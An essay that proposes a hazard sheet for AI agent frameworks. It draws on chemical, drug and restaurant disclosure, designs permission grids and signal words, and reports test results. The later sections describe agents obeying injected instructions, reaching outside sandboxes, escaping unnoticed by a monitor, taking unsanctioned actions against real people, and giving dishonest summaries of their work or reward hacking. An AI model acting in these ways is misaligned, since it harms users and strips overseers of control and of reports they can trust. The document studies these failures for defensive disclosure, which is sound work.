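OpenClaw's maintainers wrote their security pages with no required format, no outside reviewer and no specific penalty for mistakes. Each kind of disclosure in the table has at least one of these three things. The last column gives some of the best evidence on whether each kind changes what people do.

| Disclosure | Content | Author | Prior review | Duty to update | Penalty | Evidence of effect |
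|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data sheet | Sixteen fixed sections, standard hazard codes | Manufacturer | None | Within three months of learning significant new information (US) | Fines, mostly for missing documents or training; lawsuits | Almost 30% of surveyed employers switched to a less hazardous chemical |
| Pesticide label | Signal word, warnings, binding directions | Manufacturer | EPA approves the text | Maker must report new evidence of harm; EPA reviews every 15 years | Fines for makers and users; cancelled registration | Longer dicamba labels did not stop the damage; a cut-off date probably reduced it |
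| Drug insert | Seventeen fixed sections, side effect rates | Manufacturer | FDA approves the text | As soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal link | Lawsuits, mainly against brand-name makers | Use fell 5.8% on average after 20 safety advisories |
| Model or system card | Largely the developer's choice | Developer | None | No general duty; California requires a report with each new frontier model | For the largest developers, up to $1 million per violation in California; EU fines | Downloads tended to rise when researchers added cards; no evidence of safer choices |
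| A2A agent card | Fourteen fields on identity, skills and connection | Agent's developer | None | None | None specific to the card | None |

No two rows differ in only one respect, so the table can't show which feature makes a disclosure work. Comparisons within a single field are more useful.

### Which differences matter

Fixed categories make omissions visible. An empty section on a safety data sheet is easy to spot, whereas the open questions in the GovAI FactSheet let vendors write about something else, and more than half of those who completed it gave no performance results. A completed section can still be wrong, as European inspectors found with safety data sheets. Fixed categories probably make products comparable, but nobody has shown that they make authors more honest.

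The evidence for disclosing measured rates is limited. Rates let a doctor compare a drug with a placebo, which an adjective like "common" does not, but none of the prescribing studies tested whether rates helped doctors choose better. *Improving Workplace Hazard Communication*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that people struggle to tell a 1 in 100,000 hazard from a 1 in 1,000,000 one. Anthropic's prompt injection results vary widely, which suggests that a rate without its test conditions may be even worse than an adjective.

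The evidence is better for short, plain text aimed at users. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a study with the city of San Francisco and the restaurant review site Yelp. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% at restaurants scoring below a threshold, relative to the others. The researchers then added an alert to the pages of restaurants below that threshold, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert also became less likely to receive a second one. Since the score was already on the page, the format of the alert probably caused much of the extra drop. The small test in which workers understood a short chemical card better than full data sheets also supports short text.

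The effect of penalties is harder to isolate. American inspectors mostly cite employers for missing documents and training, and in Europe missing safety data sheets are now much rarer than wrong ones. Makers may be responding to what inspectors check, but supplying a sheet is also easier than supplying a correct one, so the same pattern could appear whatever the penalties were. The effect of prior approval is also uncertain. It lets an authority demand tests, but the EPA still misjudged dicamba.

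The most consistent difference is that disclosures that work tend to require only a simple, one-off action from the reader. Employers could replace a chemical once and needed to do nothing more. Doctors usually avoided forbidden drug combinations but often skipped laboratory tests, and Indiana's cut-off date for dicamba seems to have worked better than long lists of weather conditions. These comparisons have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it more likely that simple, one-off actions help.

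### The dispute over mandated disclosure

Two American law professors think that disclosure laws rarely work at all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois, then surveyed research on whether disclosure improves decisions. They conclude that it "chronically fails", because it requires an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements":

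1. Lawmakers must pick a problem that disclosure can solve and specify what to disclose, and how much.
2. The company must interpret the rule, collect the data and comply instead of resisting.
3. The reader must obtain the information, understand it and use it to make a better choice.

They also argue that disclosure can drive out better regulation. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) adds that disclosure "cannot be fixed". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) advise policymakers to decide which problems need a serious regulatory response and what kind would help.

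The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that they overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. Their main examples are loan terms, consent to medical treatment and contract small print, where an inexperienced person faces an unfamiliar decision. That describes the bookkeeper well, but not a security reviewer who compares frameworks for a living or a program that blocks a version with a known flaw.

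*From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) is more optimistic. It examines 15 American disclosure systems and describes success as a cycle in which buyers change their choices in response to new facts, and companies then improve their products to stay competitive. This is likely only if both groups use the information in their everyday decisions. Nutrition labels show how the cycle can go wrong. The government wanted to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they looked at the calories and often ignored the saturated fat.

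In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil rated eight policies, which Winston (2008), in *The Efficacy of Information Policy*, lists:

- Effective: corporate finance, mortgage lending and restaurant hygiene
- Moderately effective: nutrition labels, toxic releases and workplace chemical hazards
- Ineffective: patient safety and plant closings

The middling rating for chemical hazard disclosures seems fair. According to Issues in Science and Technology, employers made considerable use of the sheets, but workers tended to consult them only after an injury or illness.

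Winston, an economist, rejects even the top ratings and argues that there is no persuasive evidence that any of the eight policies worked. The mortgage data, for instance, left out applicants' credit histories, so they couldn't establish whether a bank was discriminating. But Winston thinks required disclosure could help where most companies in an industry want to publish something but each is afraid to go first. Makers of agent frameworks may be in this position, since one that publishes a 12% prompt injection rate looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing.

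Even optimists about disclosure accept that it is sometimes the wrong tool. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) advise against it when there is no agreed way to measure the risk, when nobody can explain the risk clearly, or when no agency can oversee the system. They prefer a ban for hazards such as mercury in food. They also warn that companies may improve only what they have to report. Hospitals that must disclose some aspects of patient safety, for example, may let other risks grow or turn away high-risk patients.

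By these criteria, a hazard sheet can disclose permissions more reliably than failure rates. There is a definite answer to whether a given version of a framework asks before deleting a file. But resistance to prompt injection has no agreed measure yet, and a maker could tune its product to whichever test the sheet required.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County is the best-known success in this debate. Since January 1998, restaurants there have had to post a letter grade in the window. Inspectors start at 100 and deduct points for each violation. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

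The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health* reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003. It also summarises a 2003 study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in which revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. Their most influential finding was that grades cut hospitalisations for foodborne illness by 20%.

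*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that this last result does not hold up. The original study used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Data from 1983 to 2009 showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the original study period. Contaminated eggs were the main cause, and cases were already falling before any restaurant posted a grade. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by 19.5% in Los Angeles County and by 40.8% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

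The original statistical model also had a flaw. It was supposed to work like this:

1. Take the change in foodborne hospitalisations in Los Angeles and subtract the change elsewhere.
2. Do the same for other digestive illnesses, which restaurant grades should not affect.
3. Subtract the second result from the first. What remains is the effect of grades.

But the model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In fact, foodborne illness fell while other digestive illness rose. Using the rest of Southern California for comparison, and measuring changes in logarithms, the correct calculation is:

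(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

That is almost no effect. The original model gives −0.28 on the same data, which would be a fall of about 24%. It also gives a similar "effect" for the other Southern Californian counties, none of which changed its grading policy in those years.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a reply with the same title, stand by their conclusion. They still find a marked decline relative to central and northern California, but not the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the benefits of grading may have spread to nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, point out that the supposed effect appears across the region in the first quarter of 1998. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, each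 inspected once or twice a year, so many could not have had a grade by then, which makes the outbreak a more convincing explanation.

Restaurant grades may still affect health. Los Angeles had only about 213 salmonella hospitalisations a year in the late 1990s, and Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2017) acknowledge in *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* that better study designs could miss even a substantial effect. A later study, described in Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), was more favourable to grading.

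The re-analysis did not cast doubt on the changes in revenue and inspection scores either. But some of the improvement in scores may come from more lenient inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project cites evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

The Los Angeles grades also depended on government inspections, about 75,000 of them in 2003 alone. Even if the grades worked as well as their supporters believe, they would be evidence for disclosure that somebody checks. They provide little evidence about a sheet that a framework maker fills in on its own.

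### Where agents differ from chemicals and drugs

Agent frameworks change far more often than chemicals or drugs, so a hazard sheet can only describe a particular version. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues) recommends documenting AI systems during development, because developers who wait may lose relevant information. A program can read a framework's default settings from each release and update the sheet within seconds, but updating failure rates takes longer because somebody has to rerun the tests.

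Hazards also depend on how the deployer configures the framework. If a deployer can allow, block or require approval for each of an agent's ten optional tools, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible configurations, far too many for the maker to test thoroughly. The shortcut for untested chemical mixtures is to assume they have the same hazards as their ingredients, but that doesn't help with tools that become dangerous only in combination. Some chemicals also become dangerous only in combination, as at Napp, but many buyers use a chemical roughly as sold, while deployers of agent frameworks routinely assemble their own combinations of tools.

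Attackers can read the sheet too, but how much this matters depends on the entry. The default settings of an open-source framework are already public, since anyone can install a copy, while details of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker a great deal. Publishing a limit on permissions is also safer than publishing a detection rate. An attacker who learns that a filter catches 90% of malicious messages can send more of them. Knowing that the bookkeeper's agent can only read the mailbox doesn't help an attacker delete anything through that connection.

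Software can also enforce a stated permission by refusing to carry out a forbidden action, whereas a pesticide label that forbids spraying in a high wind cannot stop the sprayer from working. If a framework takes its permissions from the same file that generates the sheet, an entry such as "cannot delete mail" applies even if the bookkeeper never reads it. This avoids much of the chain of steps that Ben-Shahar and Schneider consider unlikely to succeed.

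Enforcement has to cover every route to the same action. A framework might block deletion in its mail tool while the agent can still delete the same messages from the command line, so enforcing the limit in the mail service is more reliable. Most current software is also far from connecting disclosure with enforcement. Many MCP applications, for example, ignore tool hints.

The worry that disclosure will displace better regulation is more serious when makers can enforce permissions. If a maker can block bulk deletion by default, a warning about it is a poor substitute, and a rule that accepted the warning might reduce the pressure to change the default. Disclosure is easier to justify for hazards that come with the agent's job. A bookkeeper's agent, for example, has to read invoices from strangers, and no permission setting can prevent that without making the agent useless.

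## What the sheet should say about capabilities and permissions

A hazard sheet needs one half that describes the framework and another that reports the failures found in testing. The descriptive half states what an agent running on the framework can do, what the software allows by default and how a person can stop the agent. The maker can work out almost all of this from the code and settings, without counting an agent's mistakes.

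A long sheet would bury the important facts, as OpenClaw's documentation did. An entry should therefore be included only if it helps a reader decide something. These eight do:

| Entry | What the maker states | What the reader can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Version and parts | Exact version, models, built-in tools, sources of add-ons, what memory keeps | Whether the sheet applies to this copy, and whether to allow add-ons |
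| Actions | What the agent may read, write, delete, send, spend, run and delegate | Which permissions to remove and where to add approval gates |
| Credentials | Whose accounts and keys the agent uses, and where it keeps them | Whether to create a separate account |
| Isolation | Which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach | Which computer to install it on |
| Logs | What the framework records, for how long, and whether the agent can alter it | Whether to add logging first |
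| Stopping | How to stop the agent, what happens to unfinished work, and the limits on steps and cost | Whether to leave it unattended |
| Uses to avoid | Uses for which the framework lacks a protection | Whether to install it at all |
| Left to the deployer | Protections the framework does not include | What to build or buy |

### Versions, defaults and add-ons

A framework without tools can't do anything, so it has no meaningful default permissions until someone builds an agent on it. In *AgentStripes*, a scheme for rating how well agents are built, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) plan to handle this by assessing a framework through a named reference agent in its shipped default configuration. A hazard sheet should do the same. If the desktop installer and the container image have different defaults, each needs its own column.

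Because the maker can't describe thousands of add-ons written by strangers, it should state who may publish one, who checks it and which permissions a new one receives. It should also state whether the check involves reading the add-on's code or running it, because the two methods find different risks. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) tried both on a large set of add-ons. At least one method found a risk in 3,339 of them, but both methods found one in only 978. Reading the code flagged more add-ons with authority beyond their task (776 against 182), while running it flagged more in which a compromise could spread to other components (730 against 526).

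### Seven kinds of action

The most important part of the sheet is a grid with a row for each kind of action. Reading, writing, sending and spending need little explanation. Deleting includes overwriting, running code includes shell commands, and delegating means handing work to another agent, including a copy of the same one. Each row has four fields:

- Default: off, ask or on in a new installation.
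- Maximum: the most that any setting allows, and whether the agent can change that setting itself. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges.
- Undo: whether the framework or the connected service can reverse the action. The deployer's backups don't count, because the maker can't know about them.
- Gate: what the framework asks about, and whether it checks permission before every action or only at start-up.

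The timing of permission checks matters because permissions can become outdated. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer support agent relies on stored authorisation decisions. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can then use account functions that should require a new check each time.

To help prevent misleading answers, the sheet should count a gate only if the software enforces it. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval would not have counted. Naik and colleagues similarly give a safeguard that exists only in the agent's prompt at most 1 point out of 3.

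The other rule is that each row must describe the least restricted route to an action. If the mail tool requires confirmation before sending but the command line does not, the "send" row must read "on".

### Credentials, logs and stopping

An agent often works with the access rights of whoever created it. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), a governance professional in healthcare warned that an employee with access to patient records could create an agent and share it with a colleague without access, who could then get the records through the agent. The sheet should therefore state whether the agent uses its creator's account, the current user's, or its own.

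The sheet should say more about logging than "yes" or "no". In February 2026 the security company Mitiga published a demonstration of a harmful add-on disguised as a testing utility. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) reports that the add-on copied a developer's entire codebase to an outside server and left the audit log empty. The paper adds that even a full record of actions may not reveal such a theft, because the agent only did what the add-on asked. The deployer also needs to know which files and addresses the add-on should be using. The sheet should list the files and addresses each built-in tool is expected to use, and state whether the log records what the agent read and where it sent data.

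The entry on stopping should state whether the stop command works while a task is running and whether it also stops any other agents the original agent started. A stop request typed into the chat should not count as a stop command, because the agent may ignore it. The maker should also disclose what a stop leaves half done, such as a folder with only some of its files moved.

For each entry, the "Uses to avoid" field should name the missing protection that makes the use unsafe, such as "Do not use on the only copy of a file, because the framework keeps no earlier versions." Otherwise, the field could become a list of disclaimers. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That may be sound general advice, but if every maker copied it, the field would not help anyone choose a product. European chemical suppliers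 often left the same field blank or filled it in badly, so a maker with nothing to list should have to write "none identified".

### Hazards that come from combinations

A sheet that listed tools one by one would miss hazards that come from combining tools, like the one Willison described. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents that use MCP tools, notes that this kind of data theft is hard to detect because each operation, such as reading a file or sending an email, looks legitimate.

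Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often add-ons from ClawHub form dangerous combinations:

1. A program searched the text and code of 1,520 add-ons for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network.
2. The researchers defined ten forbidden combinations. One was reading files and sending data. Another was downloading something, saving it and running it.
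3. They set aside the 869 add-ons that already contained a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs.
4. For each pair, the program merged the two sets of capabilities. In 47,075 pairs (22%), the merged set contained a forbidden combination.
5. The researchers reviewed a sample of 200 of these findings, with two language models marking each one and a person making the final decision. After weighting, about 18% were real risks.

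The program was therefore wrong about four times in five, mostly because it inferred capabilities from words and code patterns. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all pairs are actually risky, assuming findings about the same pair tend to be right or wrong together. Someone with 20 add-ons has 190 pairs, so about eight would be risky at that rate, even though each add-on had passed inspection.

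These are hazards in the strict sense, because the combination of add-ons determines what an agent can do, but whether the agent does it depends largely on the model. The study found that a risky pair did not make models behave worse. When the researchers directly asked six models to download and run a program, the models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no add-ons installed and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair.

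A sheet should list the most important combinations along with a change that would break each one:

| Combination | Possible harm | How to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out | A stranger's message makes the agent leak the data | Remove the outward channel or put a gate on it |
| Network access, saving files and running code | The agent downloads and runs an attacker's program | Run code in a sandbox without network access |
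| Untrusted content and lasting memory | An injected instruction returns in later sessions | Keep outsiders' text out of memory |
| A creator's credentials and other users | Users get data they are not allowed to see | Give the agent its own limited account |

To make the first combination visible, the grid's "read" row has to list private data and content from outsiders separately. A mailbox contains both. The "send" row has to include web browsing, because browsing can also carry data out.

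The maker can't test every possible set of tools, but software can check the installed tools by merging their permissions and comparing the result with a short list. Wang and colleagues' checker takes less than a millisecond per installation, so a framework could recalculate the sheet whenever a user adds a tool.

### Three signal words

Most people won't read the grid, so the sheet also needs a single word at the top. Pesticide labels use "Danger", "Warning" and "Caution", and the same three words would work here with different triggers. Each agent would get the word for the most serious trigger it meets.

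| Signal word | Code | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DANGER | D1 | Runs code outside a sandbox without approval |
| DANGER | D2 | Deletes data permanently or spends money without approval |
| DANGER | D3 | Reads private data and untrusted content, and can send data out without approval |
| WARNING | W1 | Would meet D1, D2 or D3 if it had no approval gate |
| WARNING | W2 | Sends messages or changes data outside a sandbox without approval, but meets no D trigger |
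| CAUTION | C1 | None of the above |

A sandbox here means an environment where code can't reach the user's other files, credentials or programs. An agent that can delegate gets the most serious signal word of any agent it can delegate to. Otherwise a maker could lower an agent's signal word to CAUTION by moving the dangerous permissions to a second agent.

An approval gate lowers the signal word from DANGER only to WARNING. To lower it to CAUTION, the maker or deployer has to remove the permission or confine it to a sandbox. A gate should lower it less than these limits do, because people tire of approval prompts.

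### Whether three classes are too few

One objection is that every useful agent would be labelled DANGER, so people would soon ignore the word. Earlier attempts at classification support this worry. Wang and colleagues' rules flagged 57% of single add-ons before being applied to pairs. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a broad keyword search found that 79.8% of add-ons mentioned sensitive data or operations related to leaking it. AgentStripes has eight levels, but 17 of the 18 agents that received a level got the same one.

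The first two figures are high because the triggers were capabilities or mere words, which a useful add-on can't avoid. AgentStripes produced similar results because it caps every agent without evidence from actual runs at the third-lowest level. The triggers proposed here depend on defaults and protections, which makers and deployers can change. An agent can read mail and write code without being labelled DANGER if it runs the code in a sandbox and asks before sending anything.

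Many current frameworks would still be labeled DANGER by default. OpenClaw's default settings would meet D1. If most of its competitors' did too, that word wouldn't help anyone choose between them, although the codes and the grid would. The label would give each maker a reason to be the first to change its default. But nobody has applied these triggers to a sample of frameworks. If nearly all were labeled DANGER even when sensibly configured, the triggers would need changing.

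Coarse classes can also mislead by making different products look alike. An agent that can permanently delete one folder of drafts and one that can delete a hospital's records both meet D2. The maker can't fix this, since only the deployer knows what is in the folder. The sheet should also say, next to the word, that it doesn't cover how often the agent fails.

The sheet could instead give a more detailed profile. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classifies agent platforms on six scales, including security, autonomy and where the software runs. All eight platforms examined had different profiles, but that is easy to achieve, because even three values per scale would allow 3⁶, or 729, profiles. A security reviewer could use such a profile, but the bookkeeper would still have to work out whether it was bad. A sheet that gives a word, a few codes and the full grid can serve both readers.

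### How existing proposals compare

Several groups have already proposed parts of this sheet.

| Proposal | What a hazard sheet could borrow | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-Aware System Card | Numbered hazards, a history of fixes, automatic generation | Permissions are not among the essential parts |
| AgentStripes | A rating kept separate from the evidence for it | Which actions a particular installation allows |
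| Agent card from Elsayed and Jones | Owner, connected tools and agents, evidence of least privilege | What the framework allows before anyone configures it |
| Government guidance | A list of protections to ask about | A form for the framework maker to fill in |

*Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), proposes the Hazard-Aware System Card. Its essential parts are a description of the system and its intended use, a log of hazards with their probabilities and safeguards, and a record of the problems fixed in each version. Describing the agent's design is optional, so a maker could complete the essential parts without stating whether the agent may delete mail.

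Each hazard on the card gets an identifier. In an invented example, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developers label the problem ASH-2025-0142, strengthen a safety check and publish a new version of the card that lists the fix. Until a central body exists, each company would assign its own identifiers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit that this could cause overlaps and confusion, but consider it better than having no identifiers.

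These identifiers would suit individual flaws that people discover over time. Permission hazards need a short list of shared codes instead, like the hazard codes used for chemicals, so that D2 means the same thing on every sheet. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also suggest generating the card automatically when the developer builds the software. That would keep a hazard sheet current and answer much of the complaint that producing one is too much work.

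AgentStripes assesses how well a release is built. Language models rate up to 40 features from 0 to 3, including approval for consequential actions, isolation, recoverability and an emergency stop. The scheme also records whether the evidence comes from documentation alone, the code or actual runs. Naik and colleagues applied it to 30 public code repositories but could not determine a level for 12 of them, because the models had not seen the necessary files.

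When models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which files the models saw. This is a good reason to base the signal word on settings that a program can read rather than on a judgement of quality. Naik and colleagues also advise against using their levels to approve an agent for deployment.

Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten governance professionals and experts at large companies and drew on a survey of 370 executives. The interviewees wanted a card for each agent that lists its owner, the tools and agents it connects to, its level of autonomy and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. Of the executives surveyed, 80.2% rated automatic blocking of policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails the same way. Both researchers work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance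 software, so they have a commercial interest in the demand they report. The card they describe is for an agent that a company already runs. The maker of a framework doesn't know what task an agent will have, so it can't show that the agent's access is limited to what it needs, but it can list the default and maximum permissions that the company needs to show this.

Government guidance is mostly advice for organisations, and much of it is written as if they know what their framework allows. IMDA advises them to limit an agent's access to tools and outside systems. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that they prevent agents from writing to their own logs and maintain the ability to roll back to an earlier version. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, including retaining evidence and shutting down undesired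 activity. These practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers. A deployer can't follow this advice if the framework keeps no logs or has no working stop command, so the sheet should cover both.

NIST is also working on standards for agents, and the law firm Pillsbury lists identity and permissions, interoperability, and testing among the themes of NIST's initiative. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary for attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December. A hazard sheet should use those terms once they are final.

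### A filled-in example

Marlpit is an invented framework for handling mail and writing code. Its reference agent has a mail connector, a browser and a command line, and runs under the user's own account on a laptop. The maker fills in the grid for version 2.4 as shipped:

| Action | Default | Maximum | Undo | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | On: private mail and files, and content from outsiders | Same | Not applicable | None |
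| Write | On: all the user's files | Same | No | None |
| Delete | On: mail and files | Same | Mail for 30 days if it goes to the trash; files never | Mail tool asks before emptying the trash; commands do not ask |
| Send | On | Same | No | Mail tool asks about new addresses; browser and commands do not ask |
| Spend | Off | On, with a payment tool | No | Asks before every payment |
| Run code | On: with the user's own rights | Administrator rights | No | None |
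| Delegate | On: up to 5 copies of itself | 20 copies | No | None |

The "send" row shows why the least restricted route matters. Marlpit's maker could truthfully advertise that the agent asks before writing to a new address, but the agent could still send the same text through the browser. The agent meets all three DANGER triggers.

The one-page summary for the bookkeeper has the same information in plain words:

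| Marlpit 2.4 for desktop, as shipped | DANGER (D1, D2, D3) |
|---|---|
| What it can do without asking | Read, change and delete any file you can. Run programs. Send data out over the web. |
| What can go wrong | It may delete files for good by mistake. A stranger's email or web page may trick it into sending out your mail or files. |
| Change these settings first | Turn on the container. Turn on approval for all sending. Remove the browser if you don't need it. |
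| How to stop it | Press the Stop button, which also stops any copies. Typing "stop" in the chat may not work. |
| Do not use it | On the only copy of a file, because it keeps no earlier versions. |
| What you must provide | Backups, a separate mail account and a safe place for logs. |
| Not covered by the signal word | How often the agent makes mistakes. See the test results. |

Now suppose a six-person software company wants Marlpit to read bug reports that arrive by mail, write fixes and draft replies. It removes the browser and changes the other settings as follows:

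| Action | Company's setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | On: the bug-report mailbox and a copy of one project | Separate mail account; container |
| Write | On: the copy only | Container |
| Delete | On: the copy only, with the original stored elsewhere | Container; mail account has no permission to delete |
| Send | Ask before every reply | Framework, which keeps the mail key outside the container |
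| Spend | Off | No payment tool |
| Run code | On: in a container without network access | Container |
| Delegate | Off | Framework |

The signal word drops to WARNING. The agent still reads private code and strangers' messages, and an injected instruction in a bug report could make the agent put some of that code in a reply. An employee would have to notice the code before approving the reply, so the configuration meets W1. Mail and code still go to the company that runs the model, and the entry on parts has to name that company.

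Part of the machine-readable version of the company's sheet might look like this:

```json
{
  "framework": "Marlpit",
  "version": "2.4",
  "configuration": "bug-reports",
  "signal_word": "WARNING",
  "triggers": ["W1"],
  "actions": {
    "send": {
      "setting": "ask",
      "maximum": "on",
      "undo": false,
      "routes": ["mail"],
      "enforced_by": "framework"
    },
    "run_code": {
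      "setting": "on",
      "maximum": "on_as_administrator",
      "undo": false,
      "sandbox": true,
      "network": false,
      "enforced_by": "container"
    }
  }
}
```

The company could configure its own software not to start any agent whose triggers include a D code. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe similar checks that block a release if its card lists a hazard without the status of a remedy. If an employee later restored Marlpit's browser, the framework would recalculate the sheet, find D3 and block the agent until someone removed the browser or put a gate on it.

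## What the sheet should say about tested failures

The first half of the sheet covers what an agent can do. The second half should report how often the agent fails in tests, for at least six failure modes:

| Failure mode | Definition | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying injected instructions | The agent acts on text in a web page, message or file as if the user had written it | Hide instructions in mail and web pages, and let the attacker adapt and try again |
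| Destructive or unrequested actions | The agent deletes, changes or sends something the task did not call for | Give it routine tasks near valuable files, then compare everything before and after |
| Using access nobody granted | The agent uses a file, password or connection outside its permissions because it can reach it | Leave a gap in the sandbox with something useful on the other side |
| Leaking data | The agent passes private data to someone who should not have it, with or without an attacker | Put unique marker strings in private files and search everything the agent sends out |
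| Cheating or false reporting | The agent exploits a flaw in a check, or reports unfinished work as done | Set tasks that no honest agent can finish, and compare its summary with the log |
| Spreading failures | One agent's failure leads other agents to fail | Run the same task alone, then alongside an agent that has already failed |

Every row must contain a measured rate or the words "Not tested". The last row could instead contain "Not applicable" if the framework can run only one agent and has no memory shared between agents.

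### Injected instructions

Anthropic published two useful tests in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. One replayed 1,130 attacks from a public competition. The attacks were meant to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or make a payment. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

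In the other test, an attack program made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the program succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. Probes that inspect incoming text cut these figures to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios.

The sheet should require testing against an attacker that adapts, as in the second test. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. It has also dropped an older benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum, so scores differed little between releases.

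### Ungranted access and destructive actions

Anthropic's Siren test measures whether an agent will use access that nobody gave it. The agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). The test has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the agent to leave the sandbox or authorise it to. The models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

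Siren counts three things separately, and the results for recent models are very different:

- The agent reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.
- Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).
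- The agent used something from outside without a reasonable justification in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

A maker could truthfully report almost any of these numbers as its "sandbox escape rate". The hazard sheet should use the second measure, because it matches the definition in the table and doesn't depend on anyone's view of what was justified. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox should have their own line.

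The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models could escape when asked to. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest simulated sandbox succeeded without alerting a monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). A deployer mainly needs to know whether a model will escape without being asked, which Siren measures, but AISI's test shows how much depends on the model's restraint.

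Published rates for destructive actions are harder to interpret. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. A deployer can learn little from these figures without a description of the tasks and of what counted as destructive.

AISI's tests of Mythos 5 this summer produced a more worrying result. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 11% to 35%, because there were so few runs. An invoice agent with ordinary safeguards would probably take such actions far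 less often.

A maker should also test long sessions. Short tasks would never have exposed the failure that deleted Summer Yue's mail.

### Leaks

Accidental leaks have the weakest evidence of the six. The competition attacks against Opus 5 included attempts to steal private data, but Anthropic's card gives only a single rate for all kinds of harm combined. An agent can also leak data without an attacker, for instance by attaching the wrong client's invoice to a reply. Many makers would have to write "Not tested" here at first, which would at least show buyers what to ask about.

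### Cheating, and how it spreads

False reports are a problem even for an agent that works alone. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites figures for dishonest summaries of coding work from Anthropic's June system card, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. A deployer who updates the framework but keeps an old model to save money could therefore get much less honest reports.

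Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on cheating with 20,111 agents. The basic set-up works as follows:

1. An agent receives a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it.
2. The instructions forbid special-casing the tests, and tell the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it can't complete the task.
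3. In some conditions the agent can open a shared record of its teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected.
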